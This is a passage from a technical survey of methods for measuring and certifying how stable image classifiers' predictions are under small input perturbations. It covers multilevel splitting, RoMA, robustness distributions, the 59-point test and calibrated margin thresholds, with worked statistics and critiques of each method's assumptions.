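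If no perturbation changes the label, the bar never reaches zero, and the procedure would run forever without a stopping rule. It therefore stops once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and returns a probability of zero.

"A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness" tests multilevel splitting on a six-input network that classifies whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting gave the right answer on all 500, while plain random sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172 violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

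This is good evidence that splitting finds rare violations when there are only six inputs. The verifiers gave no probabilities, so the team could check its probability estimates only against plain counting, where violations were common enough to count. The same was true for larger networks, including one with about two million parameters that classified photographs into 100 classes. The two methods agreed there too, but inputs with more dimensions needed more steps. On CIFAR-10, some settings used 2,000 steps per copy.

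A violation found by splitting is real, because the procedure ends with inputs that anyone can check. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence, because the search moves towards smaller leads and may miss a small region of wrong labels if the lead does not shrink near it. Baluta and colleagues point out that splitting, unlike PROVERO, does not give its result at a confidence level chosen by the user. Repeated runs show how much the estimate varies, but they could all miss the same region.

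### Calculating the probability from gradients

If the decision boundaries near an input are flat, we can calculate the flip probability without counting flips. For two classes and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it is Φ(−r/σ), where r is the distance to the boundary. With more classes, each other class has its own boundary with the predicted class, and noise may cross several at once, so adding the separate probabilities would count those cases more than once.

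Suppose σ is 0.25 and the boundaries with two rival classes are 0.5 and 0.6 away from the input. Noise crosses the first boundary with probability 2.3% and the second with probability 0.8%. If both boundaries face the same way, any noise that crosses the second also crosses the first, so the flip probability is 2.3%. If the boundaries are at right angles, the flip probability is 3.1%. Han and colleagues handle any arrangement of boundaries with the multivariate normal distribution, using the distance to each boundary and the angles between boundaries.

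Two estimators apply this to a neural network. The Taylor estimator treats the network as linear around the input. For each rival class, it divides the original class's lead over that class by σ times the length of the lead's gradient, which gives the distance to the boundary in standard deviations of the noise. The MMSE estimator first averages the lead and its gradient over a few noisy copies of the input, which gives a better linear approximation at the distances the noise reaches. Five copies were enough in practice.

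The main assumption is that the boundaries are nearly flat on the scale of the noise. Han and colleagues derived error bounds for the case where the original class's lead over each rival is a quadratic function of the input, so the boundaries are curved. For the Taylor estimator, the bound grows with σ and with the strongest curvature in any direction. For MMSE, it depends on how far the strongest curvature exceeds the average. Equal curvature in every direction does not make MMSE less accurate in high dimensions. The noise there has almost constant length, so the curved term adds almost the same amount to every noisy copy of the input, and averaging over the copies includes that amount in the estimate.

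In tests, MMSE was more accurate than the Taylor estimator, and both worked best with weak noise. They also stayed accurate at higher noise levels on networks trained to have small gradients, whose boundaries are closer to flat. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, counting with 10,000 samples per image took 20 minutes, while MMSE took 6 seconds and the Taylor estimator took 2 seconds.

Counting with 10,000 samples was also the reference for accuracy, so the tests provide little evidence of how accurate the estimators are for probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. The estimators also depend on gradients, which makes them vulnerable to gradient masking. The staircase layer from the dispute over CLEVER would make every gradient zero and the estimated distance infinite, although counting would still detect the flips. A developer could use these estimators to screen a large test set quickly,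 then count flips on a random sample of images to check the result.

### RoMA and the shape of the tail

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, fits a curve to the model's confidence scores and reads the flip probability off its tail. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, intended it for safety engineering, and it needs only the model's outputs. The scores it uses are softmax outputs, which are logits rescaled to be positive and add up to 1. It works as follows:

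1. Draw about 1,000 random perturbations of the input within an ℓ∞ ball.
2. For each perturbed copy, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any class except the original prediction.
3. Test whether these values could come from a normal distribution. If they fail, apply a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value v by (vᵏ − 1)/k with a suitable power k, and test again. If they fail a second time, stop without a result.
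4. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the values, and read off the probability that a new value exceeds a threshold. If step 3 transformed the values, transform the threshold in the same way.

In the paper's first example, the mean is 0.499, the standard deviation is 0.059 and the threshold is 0.6. The threshold is therefore 0.101/0.059 = 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a probability of 4.4% and a robustness score of 95.6%. (The paper prints 1.741 and 95.91%.)

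The 96% score ignores label changes made with low confidence. RoMA counts a flip only if the model gives the wrong class a confidence of at least 60%, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. A class with a confidence above 50% is always the model's prediction, and the fitted curve puts the wrong class above 50% on 49% of the copies, so in this example the label changes on about half of the copies or more. The score makes sense only if the deployed system issues warnings below 60%.

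The first paper did not compare RoMA with exact answers. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, did so before applying the method to language models. They used Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into smaller and smaller pieces until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe volume. It finished on six small synthetic networks:

| Exact flip probability | RoMA's estimate | Time for Exact Count | Time for RoMA |
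|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | 9.6% | 44 min | 8 min |
| 20.9% | 20.8% | 13 min | 8 min |
| 50.3% | 50.5% | 62 min | 8 min |
| 55.4% | 54.4% | 6 min | 8 min |
| 68.2% | 67.9% | 4 min | 8 min |
| 95.4% | 95.4% | 59 min | 7 min |

On the six networks where Exact Count finished, RoMA was never more than one percentage point off, though it was slower on two of them. Exact Count failed to finish within 24 hours on six other networks. Five of those were for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes on them. RoMA is therefore faster on larger networks, but its accuracy on them is unknown.

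The comparison does not test RoMA's main purpose. Levy and Katz introduced the curve because label changes can be too rare to count, but the lowest probability known exactly in this comparison was 10.6%. Counting label changes in about 10,000 samples would estimate the probability for each of these networks with a typical error of half a percentage point or less, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

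RoMA's estimates for rare flips depend on the values being normally distributed. In the first paper, only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gave normally distributed values without a transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result on 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. A normality test on 1,000 values can only detect departures from normality that show up in those values, although Levy and Katz describe the test as guaranteeing the soundness of the scores.

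Suppose 99.9% of perturbed copies give values from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.06, while the other 0.1% fall in a region where the model gives a wrong label high confidence. A sample of 1,000 misses that region 37% of the time. When it does, all the sampled values come from the normal distribution, so they will usually pass the normality test. The threshold of 0.6 is five standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA estimates a flip probability of about 3 in 10 million. The true probability is 1 in 1,000, over 3,000 times higher.

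Counting how often the prediction changes would do better with the same sample. If it never changes in 1,000 random draws, the upper limit on the rate of change is 0.3% at 95% confidence. A developer who uses RoMA should report this limit alongside the score and treat any lower figure as an extrapolation.

### The perturbation distribution decides the answer

All these methods need a perturbation distribution, and the choice of distribution can affect the result far more than the choice of method. In the PRBench figures given earlier, ordinary training did better than adversarial training under uniform noise of ±0.03 but much worse under noise of ±0.12. A developer could therefore justify either kind of training by choosing the noise width.

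Noise distributions with the same limit on each pixel can also differ in strength. If the noise is independent across pixels and the decision boundary is flat, the rate of flips depends mainly on the noise's standard deviation. Uniform noise of ±16/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so it should produce about as many flips as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.036. A report that gives only the limit omits the standard deviation, which affects the flip rate most.

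Wang and colleagues trained a generator to find damaging noise distributions. It draws a coarse pattern from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, enlarges it to the size of the image and squeezes every pixel change into the permitted range. Enlarging makes neighbouring pixels change together, and such noise can push an image across a decision boundary much more often than independent noise. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the correct class's lead. The team then counts prediction changes on test images in the usual way.

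At a limit of 16/255, they obtained these results for four CIFAR-10 networks. Each figure is the share of correct predictions that stayed correct:

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% |
| WideResNet50 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 81.3% |
| ResNet50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% |

Under AutoAttack at the same limit, every network kept 0.01% or less. ResNet18 ranked first of the four under uniform and Gaussian noise but third under learned noise.

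Part of that reversal comes from the search. The generator produces noise from features that a network extracts from the image, and in the table each network supplied its own features. When ResNet18 supplied the features instead, the generated noise reduced ResNet50's score from 86.8% to 80.1%. ResNet50 still came first, but its lead over ResNet18 shrank from about 10 points to 4. A version of the generator whose mixture depended only on the image's true class lowered ResNet18's score to 64.9%, compared with 76.3% in the table. Like an attack distance, a score under learned noise is an upper bound on the true minimum, so a better search can lower the score.

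A developer who can list the plausible faults can bound the flip probability without knowing how often each fault occurs. The flip probability under a mixture of faults is the average of the individual faults' flip probabilities, weighted by how common each fault is, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For example, if the worst fault on the list changes 2% of predictions, any mixture of the listed faults changes at most 2%.

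To have the same confidence in all the estimates together, the developer divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of fault types. For ten types, a margin of error of one percentage point and 95% overall confidence, the sample size for each type rises from about 18,400 to about 30,000. The resulting limit covers any mixture of the ten types. It does not cover faults missing from the list, or two faults acting on the same image unless the developer lists that combination as its own type.

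## How stability varies across a test set and between models

Robust accuracy at one radius gives the share of test points that pass, but not how far beyond that radius they stay stable or how far short the others fall. Plotting the stability radius of every test point, or a bound on it, shows both.

### The robustness distribution

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) plot these radii as a cumulative curve whose height at ε is the share of points with a stability radius below ε. Suppose five images have radii of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.12. At ε = 0.035 the height is 40%, because two of the five radii are smaller than that, so robust accuracy is 60%. The curve crosses 50% at the median, 0.04. The mean, 0.05, is the area between the curve and the 100% line.

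For each image, the team used a complete verifier to search a grid of 200 ℓ∞ radii from 0.001 to 0.399, running two queries at a time. They could skip the smaller query if the verifier proved stability at the larger radius, or the larger query if it found a label change at the smaller radius. The search averaged about 12 queries and 3.5 processor-hours per image. If queries timed out, the team recorded the largest radius it had proved, so the curves show certified radii.

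They tested 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified. Two of the networks compare as follows on the training images:

| | Network A (net) | Network B (relu_4_1024) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest radius | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Stable at 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Stable at 0.04 | 49% | 66% |
| Mean radius | 0.042 | 0.073 |

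A developer who tested only at 0.012, a common choice, would pick Network A, but one who tested at 0.04 would pick Network B. Network B also misclassified 7 of the 100 images, and counting those as failures instead of leaving them out lowers its stable share from 93% to 86%.

Bosman and colleagues suggest that training images are enough for judging a network, but their results don't justify giving up held-out data. They found no statistically significant difference between the curves for training and test images, but with about 100 images in each set, their test detects a difference only if the curves are about 19 percentage points apart somewhere. The mean radius was smaller on the test images for ten of the 12 networks and larger for none, though this may be because the 100 test images, which all the networks shared, were harder.

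Radii measured on one network are poor predictors of the radii on another. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between the radii of the same test images averaged 0.39 and fell as low as 0.13. A single curve for all classes can also hide the less robust ones. Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, found significant differences between classes in most cases on MNIST, so a digit classifier might be much easier to fool on some digits than on others.

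Exact curves are available only for small networks. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier finished no queries for 19% to 62% of the images, and dropping those images would bias the curve towards images that are easy to verify. Plotting attack distances avoids the time-outs but puts the curve too far to the right, because an attack distance is an upper bound on the true radius. VERONA's open-source *Neural Network Robustness Analysis Framework* supports both verifiers and attacks. The true curve lies between the curves for certified radii and attack distances, so an evaluator can bound it by plotting both.

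### Why the average radius misleads

A few large values can dominate a mean. If the fifth image in the example had a radius of 0.42 instead of 0.12, the mean would rise from 0.05 to 0.11 even though the other four radii were unchanged.

The problem is serious in randomized smoothing, where researchers often rank training methods by average certified radius, counting misclassified points as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach an arbitrarily large average, given enough noisy copies per input. Noise never changes this classifier's answer, so only the number of copies limits the radius it can certify.

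They give an example with two equally common classes and noise of σ = 1. A constant classifier is right on half the inputs. A second model gives the right class on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its smoothed version is always right. Their average certified radii are:

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
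| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 the useless model always ranks first. This happens because the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), rises very steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the highest average certified radii classified fewer images correctly than plain training on noisy images. They then achieved the highest average yet reported on CIFAR-10 by making a few changes to that plain training, including discarding the hard images. Of ten earlier papers that claimed the best results with their own trained models, seven based the claim on the average alone.

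Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set instead. This is equivalent to the robustness distribution, because the share of inputs certified at radius r equals the share with p of at least Φ(r/σ).

### The robustness margin

Someone who needs a single number can take a low quantile of the curve. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, define the robustness margin as the radius at which only a permitted share σ (here a probability, not a noise level) of correctly classified inputs fail. With σ = 5%, the margin is the radius at which 95% of those inputs are still stable. The user sets σ by choosing a tolerable failure rate, which engineers are used to doing.

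Networks A and B had the same margin at σ = 5%. B's mean radius was much larger because B had larger radii on the images that were already stable.

Kielhöfer and colleagues give two ways to put a confidence interval around the margin. One makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. With 100 test points, the number whose radius is below the true margin follows a binomial distribution with mean 5. This number is between 2 and 10 with 95% probability, so the interval runs from the second-smallest radius to the eleventh-smallest.

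The other method assumes that the radii are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. To estimate the margin, it takes the mean of the logarithms, subtracts 1.645 of their standard deviations, and converts the result back to a radius. It uses a noncentral t distribution to account for uncertainty in the estimated mean and standard deviation. For example, one of the 12 MNIST networks had a mean radius of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. If its radii are log-normal, the margin is about 0.028, and with 100 points the 95% interval runs from about 0.024 to 0.032.

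To compare the methods, the team computed 1,000 radii for each of three MNIST networks and repeatedly drew samples of 10 to 850 from them. The log-normal method needed about 100 radii to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, while the other method needed at least 200. With too little data, both methods usually reported a tie rather than naming the wrong network.

The assumption-free method was unreliable below 20 points because of how it sets the lower limit. With ten points, it uses the smallest radius. The lower limit is therefore too high whenever all ten radii exceed the true margin, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

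The log-normal assumption may not hold for the smallest radii, and the margin depends on the lowest 5%. Bosman and colleagues could not reject the assumption for 11 of their 12 networks, but with 100 data points their test can miss a gap of nearly 14 percentage points between the data and the fitted curve. In the example above, a log-normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would put only one radius in seven million below 0.005. But the smallest certified radius was 0.003 both among the network's 95 correctly classified training images and among its 97 test images. Unless time-outs caused both values, very small radii are much more common than the curve predicts. Bosman and colleagues also adversarially trained two of the architectures, each in two ways, and the log-normal assumption failed on test images for all four resulting networks. The assumption-free method is safer for such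 networks, though it takes twice as much computation.

Kielhöfer and colleagues advise adding test points until the intervals of two networks no longer overlap. This saves computation, but each check gives the intervals another chance to separate by luck, so the final error rate is higher than the stated 5%. An evaluator who wants the stated rate should fix the number of points in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

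### Fifty-nine stable points

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a fixed radius. Draw 59 in-distribution test points at random and check each with a sound certifier. If only 95% of inputs were stable, all 59 would pass with probability

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If less than 95% of the distribution were stable at a given radius, 59 randomly drawn test points would all pass with probability below 5%. So if all 59 pass, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the distribution is stable at that radius. Testing 58 points is not quite enough, because they would all pass with probability 0.051 if exactly 95% of the distribution were stable. With 59 passes and the same confidence level, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of only 84%.

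The evaluator does not have to choose the radius beforehand, because the smallest certified radius among the 59 points is a 95% lower confidence limit on the 5% robustness margin, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Showing that 99% of inputs are stable takes 299 points without a failure, and showing that 99.9% are stable takes 2,995. A model that is stable on 99% of inputs has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 checks, so a developer who expects an occasional failure can plan to test 93 points and allow one failure. The developer must decide this before testing, because drawing another 59 points after a failure raises the chance that an inadequate model passes from 4.8% to 9.5%.

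If an attack replaces the certifier, 59 survivors show only that at least 95% of inputs survive that attack.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A measurement describes one trained network, and retraining with a different random seed can change the result a great deal. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed only in their seed. Their accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3 of the 100 test inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9. It certified 83 more inputs for the best seed than for the worst. By comparison, the largest improvement in the 11 papers that Le and Cao surveyed was 9.85 percentage points.

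Ten seeds are a small sample, but enough to show that the spread is large. Under the usual normal approximation, the 95% interval for the standard deviation starts at about 20. The small test set can't explain this spread, because if all ten networks had the same true share of certifiable inputs, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 5.

However, the size of the 28.9-point spread depends heavily on the chosen radius. The average certified share falls from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so making every certified radius 0.001 larger or smaller changes the share by about 30 points in this range. The spread therefore corresponds to radii that differ between seeds by roughly 0.001, or about 14%. This difference is real but much less dramatic, and comparing margins or medians would have shown it more fairly.

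The contrast with accuracy is also partly a product of the design, because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. They used ordinary training, and the spread between seeds may differ for the methods in the surveyed papers, which are meant to increase certified robustness. The verifier also had only five minutes per input, so some uncertified inputs may be stable. Bosman and colleagues found mean radii of 0.027 to 0.073 on their MNIST networks, which makes widespread instability at 0.007 a little surprising, although the architectures differ. Attacking the uncertified inputs would show how many are unstable.

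The Mars images give weaker evidence that some seeds produce more stable networks than others. At five of the six radii tested, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.9 to 6.3 inputs, and chance alone could produce 4 to 5 if the networks were equally good. The correlation between the two halves of the test set was 0.31 at one radius and 0.42 to 0.83 at the others. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.40 to 0.79. On MNIST, the lowest correlation was 0.966, and its interval starts at 0.86, so a good seed there does stay good on new inputs.

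Developers therefore have to repeat the measurement after every retraining, and researchers comparing two training methods need several seeds for each. A certificate or measurement for the network that a developer ships still holds for that network.

### Certified points that are wrong or out of distribution

A robustness distribution usually leaves out misclassified points, but when a model is deployed, nobody knows which predictions are wrong. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) therefore certified test images without regard to their labels. They used four small networks that recognise ten kinds of German traffic sign.

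Wrong predictions tended to have smaller certified radii. In one example, the network is right on about 90% of images and wrong on about 8%. Requiring at least a small certified radius lowers these shares to 80% and 2%, so it removes about 75% of the wrong predictions and 11% of the right ones. About 98% of the remaining predictions are right, compared with 92% before, and the other 2% are certified but wrong. The requirement filters out errors, though a threshold on the model's confidence might do as well with far less computation.

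The filter does not work on inputs from outside the training distribution. Franco and colleagues prove that a ReLU network becomes easy to certify far from its training data. For almost any input x, once a scaling factor α is large enough, αx stays in a single region where the network is linear as α keeps growing. In that region, the lead of the top class grows in proportion to α while its slope stays fixed. The stability radius of a linear function is the lead divided by the slope, so the radius grows without limit, even if the input is meaningless.

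Real images have bounded pixel values, so they may never get that far, and the experiments gave mixed results. Franco and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen traffic sign had a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen image from another dataset. The figure would be 50% if radii carried no information about where an image came from. It was between 55% and 72% for three traffic-sign networks with adversarial or noise-based training. For a fourth network, which had been trained to recognise foreign images, it was 19% when the other images came from CIFAR-10. Standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs scored about 98% or more on the same network and images.

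A large certified radius is therefore not evidence that an input comes from the distribution on which the developer measured stability. A deployed system needs to check this separately.

### From test points to global statements

A classifier that uses more than one class cannot be stable everywhere because, as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Its definition of global robustness therefore allows the model to abstain, and requires only that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner point out another drawback of definitions over all possible inputs, which is that most of these inputs are meaningless, so a verifier can end up checking images that no camera would produce. They propose modelling the data distribution and verifying the network with respect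 to it.

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, 2019) instead limits how often instability occurs, requiring the network to be stable with probability at least 1 − ε over the input distribution. The proposed algorithm first computes a region that is certain to contain every violation but may be too large. It then samples mainly from that region to estimate how much of it violates the property.

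*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) saves computation in a different way, by running multi-level splitting, the rare-event method described earlier, on only some of its inputs. It draws the inputs from a generator, perturbs each at random, and records the mean and spread of the resulting margins. Splitting estimates the flip probability for some of these inputs, and a linear model fitted to them predicts the risk for the rest. The result is a cumulative curve of risk over the whole sample, and its accuracy depends on the quality of both the generator and the linear fit.

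Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that such definitions nest one probability inside another, such as the probability that the flip probability stays below a limit, and that each layer adds a parameter to justify. They propose a single measure, tower robustness, which they evaluate with a hypothesis test. A single figure is easier to interpret but doesn't show how stability varies across inputs. An average flip probability of 1% could mean that every input flips 1% of the time, or that 1% of inputs always flip.

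The most developed guarantee comes from Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*. It concerns inputs on which the model is confident. A counterexample is an input with confidence of at least κ but a stability radius below ρ. The method draws a large random sample and measures both quantities for every point. If the sample contains no counterexample for some pair (ρ, κ), then

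P(radius < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min

where p_min is the smallest share of inputs that must reach confidence κ, and ε is a tolerance that determines the sample size. The guarantee covers all such pairs at once, so the user can choose ρ and κ after seeing the data. It relies on the sample being an ε-net, meaning that it contains at least one point from every set of counterexamples with probability ε or more. Each point matters only through its confidence and its radius, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, classes or weights.

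With ε = 0.0025, p_min = 5% and 99% confidence, the method needs 31,635 points to limit the failure rate among confident inputs to 5%. Limiting it to 1% among the most confident 1% of inputs takes 989,534 points. Many of these points are needed because the guarantee covers every pair of ρ and κ. A developer who fixes one ρ and one κ in advance can instead use the reasoning of the 59-point test. If 90 confident inputs are all certified stable, the same 5% limit holds at 99% confidence. If only one input in 20 is that confident, the developer has to run the model on about 1,800 inputs to find 90, but the certifier has to check only those 90.

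Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantee in 230 runs on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and in 211 runs the results on separate test images were consistent with it. Some of the 19 exceptions may be due to how they obtained the samples. No validation set contains a million images, so they added Gaussian noise to the images they had. The theorem requires independent draws from the data distribution, and noisy copies of the same image don't meet that requirement.

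How the user measures the radius also affects what the guarantee covers. Blohm and colleagues used a verifier for some MNIST networks, so the guarantee there concerns true stability. For CIFAR-10 they used projected gradient descent, so the guarantee limits only how often confident inputs have a short attack distance.

They also prove a version of this limit for samples from a slightly different distribution. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is Λ, the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the settings above, a shift of 0.01 raises the limit from 5% to 31%. Confident inputs are a small part of the distribution, so a small shift can change a large share of them.

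## Predicting the stability of new inputs from earlier measurements

Measurements on a test set can show what share of future inputs will be stable, but not which ones. To judge a new input with little compute, a developer needs a quantity that is available from a single model run and that earlier measurements have tied to stability. The logit margin is the obvious candidate. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found that in some robust models a narrow margin identifies the inputs that are easiest to attack. The developer still has to decide how wide the margin must be to treat an input as stable.

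### How far the logits must move to change a label

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) starts from an inequality that holds for every model, input and perturbation. Suppose a perturbation changes the logit vector by Δ and flips the label from class a to class b.

1. Before the perturbation, a's logit was above b's by at least the margin. Afterwards it is not above b's at all. The two logits must therefore have moved by at least the margin between them: |Δa| + |Δb| ≥ margin.
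2. The sum of two positive numbers is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, so |Δa| + |Δb| ≤ √2 · √(Δa² + Δb²).
3. The length ‖Δ‖ counts the changes in all the logits, including these two, so √(Δa² + Δb²) ≤ ‖Δ‖.

Together, these steps show that whenever the label flips,

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

For example, a two-class model with logits of 5 and 3 has a margin of 2. Lowering the first logit by 1 and raising the second by 1 produces a tie, which counts as a flip. Here ‖Δ‖ = √2 and the right-hand side is exactly 2, so no constant smaller than √2 would work.

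This is the Lipschitz argument with a measured change in the logits, Δ, in place of the bound from a Lipschitz constant. It doesn't directly help with a new image, because measuring Δ requires running the model on the perturbed image, which already shows whether the label flips.

### A threshold from 999 calibration images

Kalita and Singh get around this by measuring how far the logits move on other images. They use six mild perturbations: a rotation of 2°, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. With 999 calibration images and a 5% level, their rule works as follows:

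1. Run the model on each calibration image and its six perturbed copies. Record R, which is √2 times the largest of the six changes in the logits.
2. Sort the 999 values of R and take the 950th smallest as the threshold, because 95% of 999 + 1 is 950.
3. For a new image, run the model once and approve the prediction if its margin exceeds the threshold.

The calibration images need no labels. The method guarantees at most a 5% probability that a new image both is approved and has its prediction changed by one of the six perturbations.

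To see why, suppose the rule approves an image and a perturbation flips it. By the inequality, the image's R is at least its margin, which is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 50 places are above the threshold, so the probability that R exceeds it is 5%.

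This argument requires the 1,000 values to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if the images are drawn independently from one distribution, but fails if the new image comes from a different camera or an attacker. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 images, the true share of new images with R above the threshold is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%.

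### What the 5% leaves open

The rule covers only the perturbations used in calibration, at the strengths used. It does not cover a 5° rotation or a change that an attacker designs. An attack that makes the model very confident in a wrong class also widens the margin, so the attacked image may well pass the rule.

The guarantee also does not limit the share of approved images that flip. If the rule approves 10% of images, half of those could flip and the joint probability of approval and flipping would still be 5%. At the 5% level, the rule approved only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks (CNNs) that Kalita and Singh tested, so all of those images could have flipped without breaking the guarantee.

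A developer who wants an upper limit on the share of approved images that flip can test approved images separately. If none of 299 approved test images flips under the six perturbations, then at most 1% of approved images do, with 95% confidence.

Kalita and Singh tested the rule in 84 runs on CNNs and transformers, a newer type of network, with four image datasets. The joint rate never exceeded the chosen level:

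| Level | Images approved | Approved and flipped | Highest rate in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

None of the 84 runs had a violation, but this is limited evidence because some runs had too few approved images for a violation to be possible. A better test is how often R exceeded the threshold. That rate was significantly above the chosen level in 6 of the 84 runs, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

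At the 5% level, only about one approved image in a thousand flipped, and this low rate is more useful to a developer than the guarantee. The rule is very cautious because it assumes that the logits move in the most damaging direction, which they seldom do, so it also rejects many stable images. It approved 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, but almost none for CNNs on CIFAR-10.

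Calibrating on the flips themselves would waste less. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses conformal risk control, which makes this possible. With 999 calibration images, a developer would choose the lowest margin threshold at which no more than 49 images both have a margin above it and flip. The probability that a new image does both is again at most 5%, since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05. But if no more than 49 calibration images flip, this version approves every new image, including the ones that flip.

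The original rule mostly stopped approving images when the data changed. It approved between 0.02% and 0.8% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and none of those flipped. This result is reassuring for these corruptions, but the theorem does not guarantee it for others.

### Stability and correctness

A prediction that stays the same when the input changes slightly seems more trustworthy. Kalita and Singh compared two ways of finding wrong predictions. The first uses the model's confidence, which is its highest class probability. The second uses a consistency score, which gives equal weight to the share of the six perturbations that leave the label unchanged and to how little the perturbations change the model's confidence.

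They measured each by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that carries no information gets 0.5. Across 201 evaluations on clean images, plain confidence did better on average for every group of models:

| Models | Evaluations | Plain confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs with only the last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
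| Transformers with only the last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 |

For the first group, the deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score also needs seven model runs per image and took 8 to 15 times as long in practice.

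The flip inequality helps explain this result. Whether a label flips depends on the margin and how far the logits move, and the model's clean output already contains the margin. The perturbations can therefore reveal errors only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same clean output. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no difference. Within a group, the size of the movement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.515.

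Averaging the model's predictions over slightly shifted and mirrored copies of an input predicted stability better than measuring how much those predictions disagree. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the confidence of the averaged prediction scored 0.939, compared with 0.920 for plain confidence.

Consistency does help when something has distorted the model's confidence. On images with added noise, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Noise makes these networks overconfident. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on it. A score based on blurring alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

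This advantage is hard to use without knowing what is wrong with the images. The consistency score did worse than the margin on blurred images, and over all 19 corruptions in the benchmark it scored slightly lower than plain confidence (0.828 against 0.835). Combining both kinds of score improved the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination to labelled images with the same corruption, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images.

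Attacks distort confidence even more. Kalita and Singh tested how well each score separates clean images from images altered by projected gradient descent. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83 and plain confidence had 0.37. At 8/255, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.02.

The figure of 0.02 understates how well confidence can detect attacked images. It means the attacked images almost always had higher confidence than the clean ones, so a detector that flags unusually high confidence would score about 0.98 and beat the consistency score. An attacker could avoid that detector by stopping the attack earlier, but attackers can adapt to the consistency score too.

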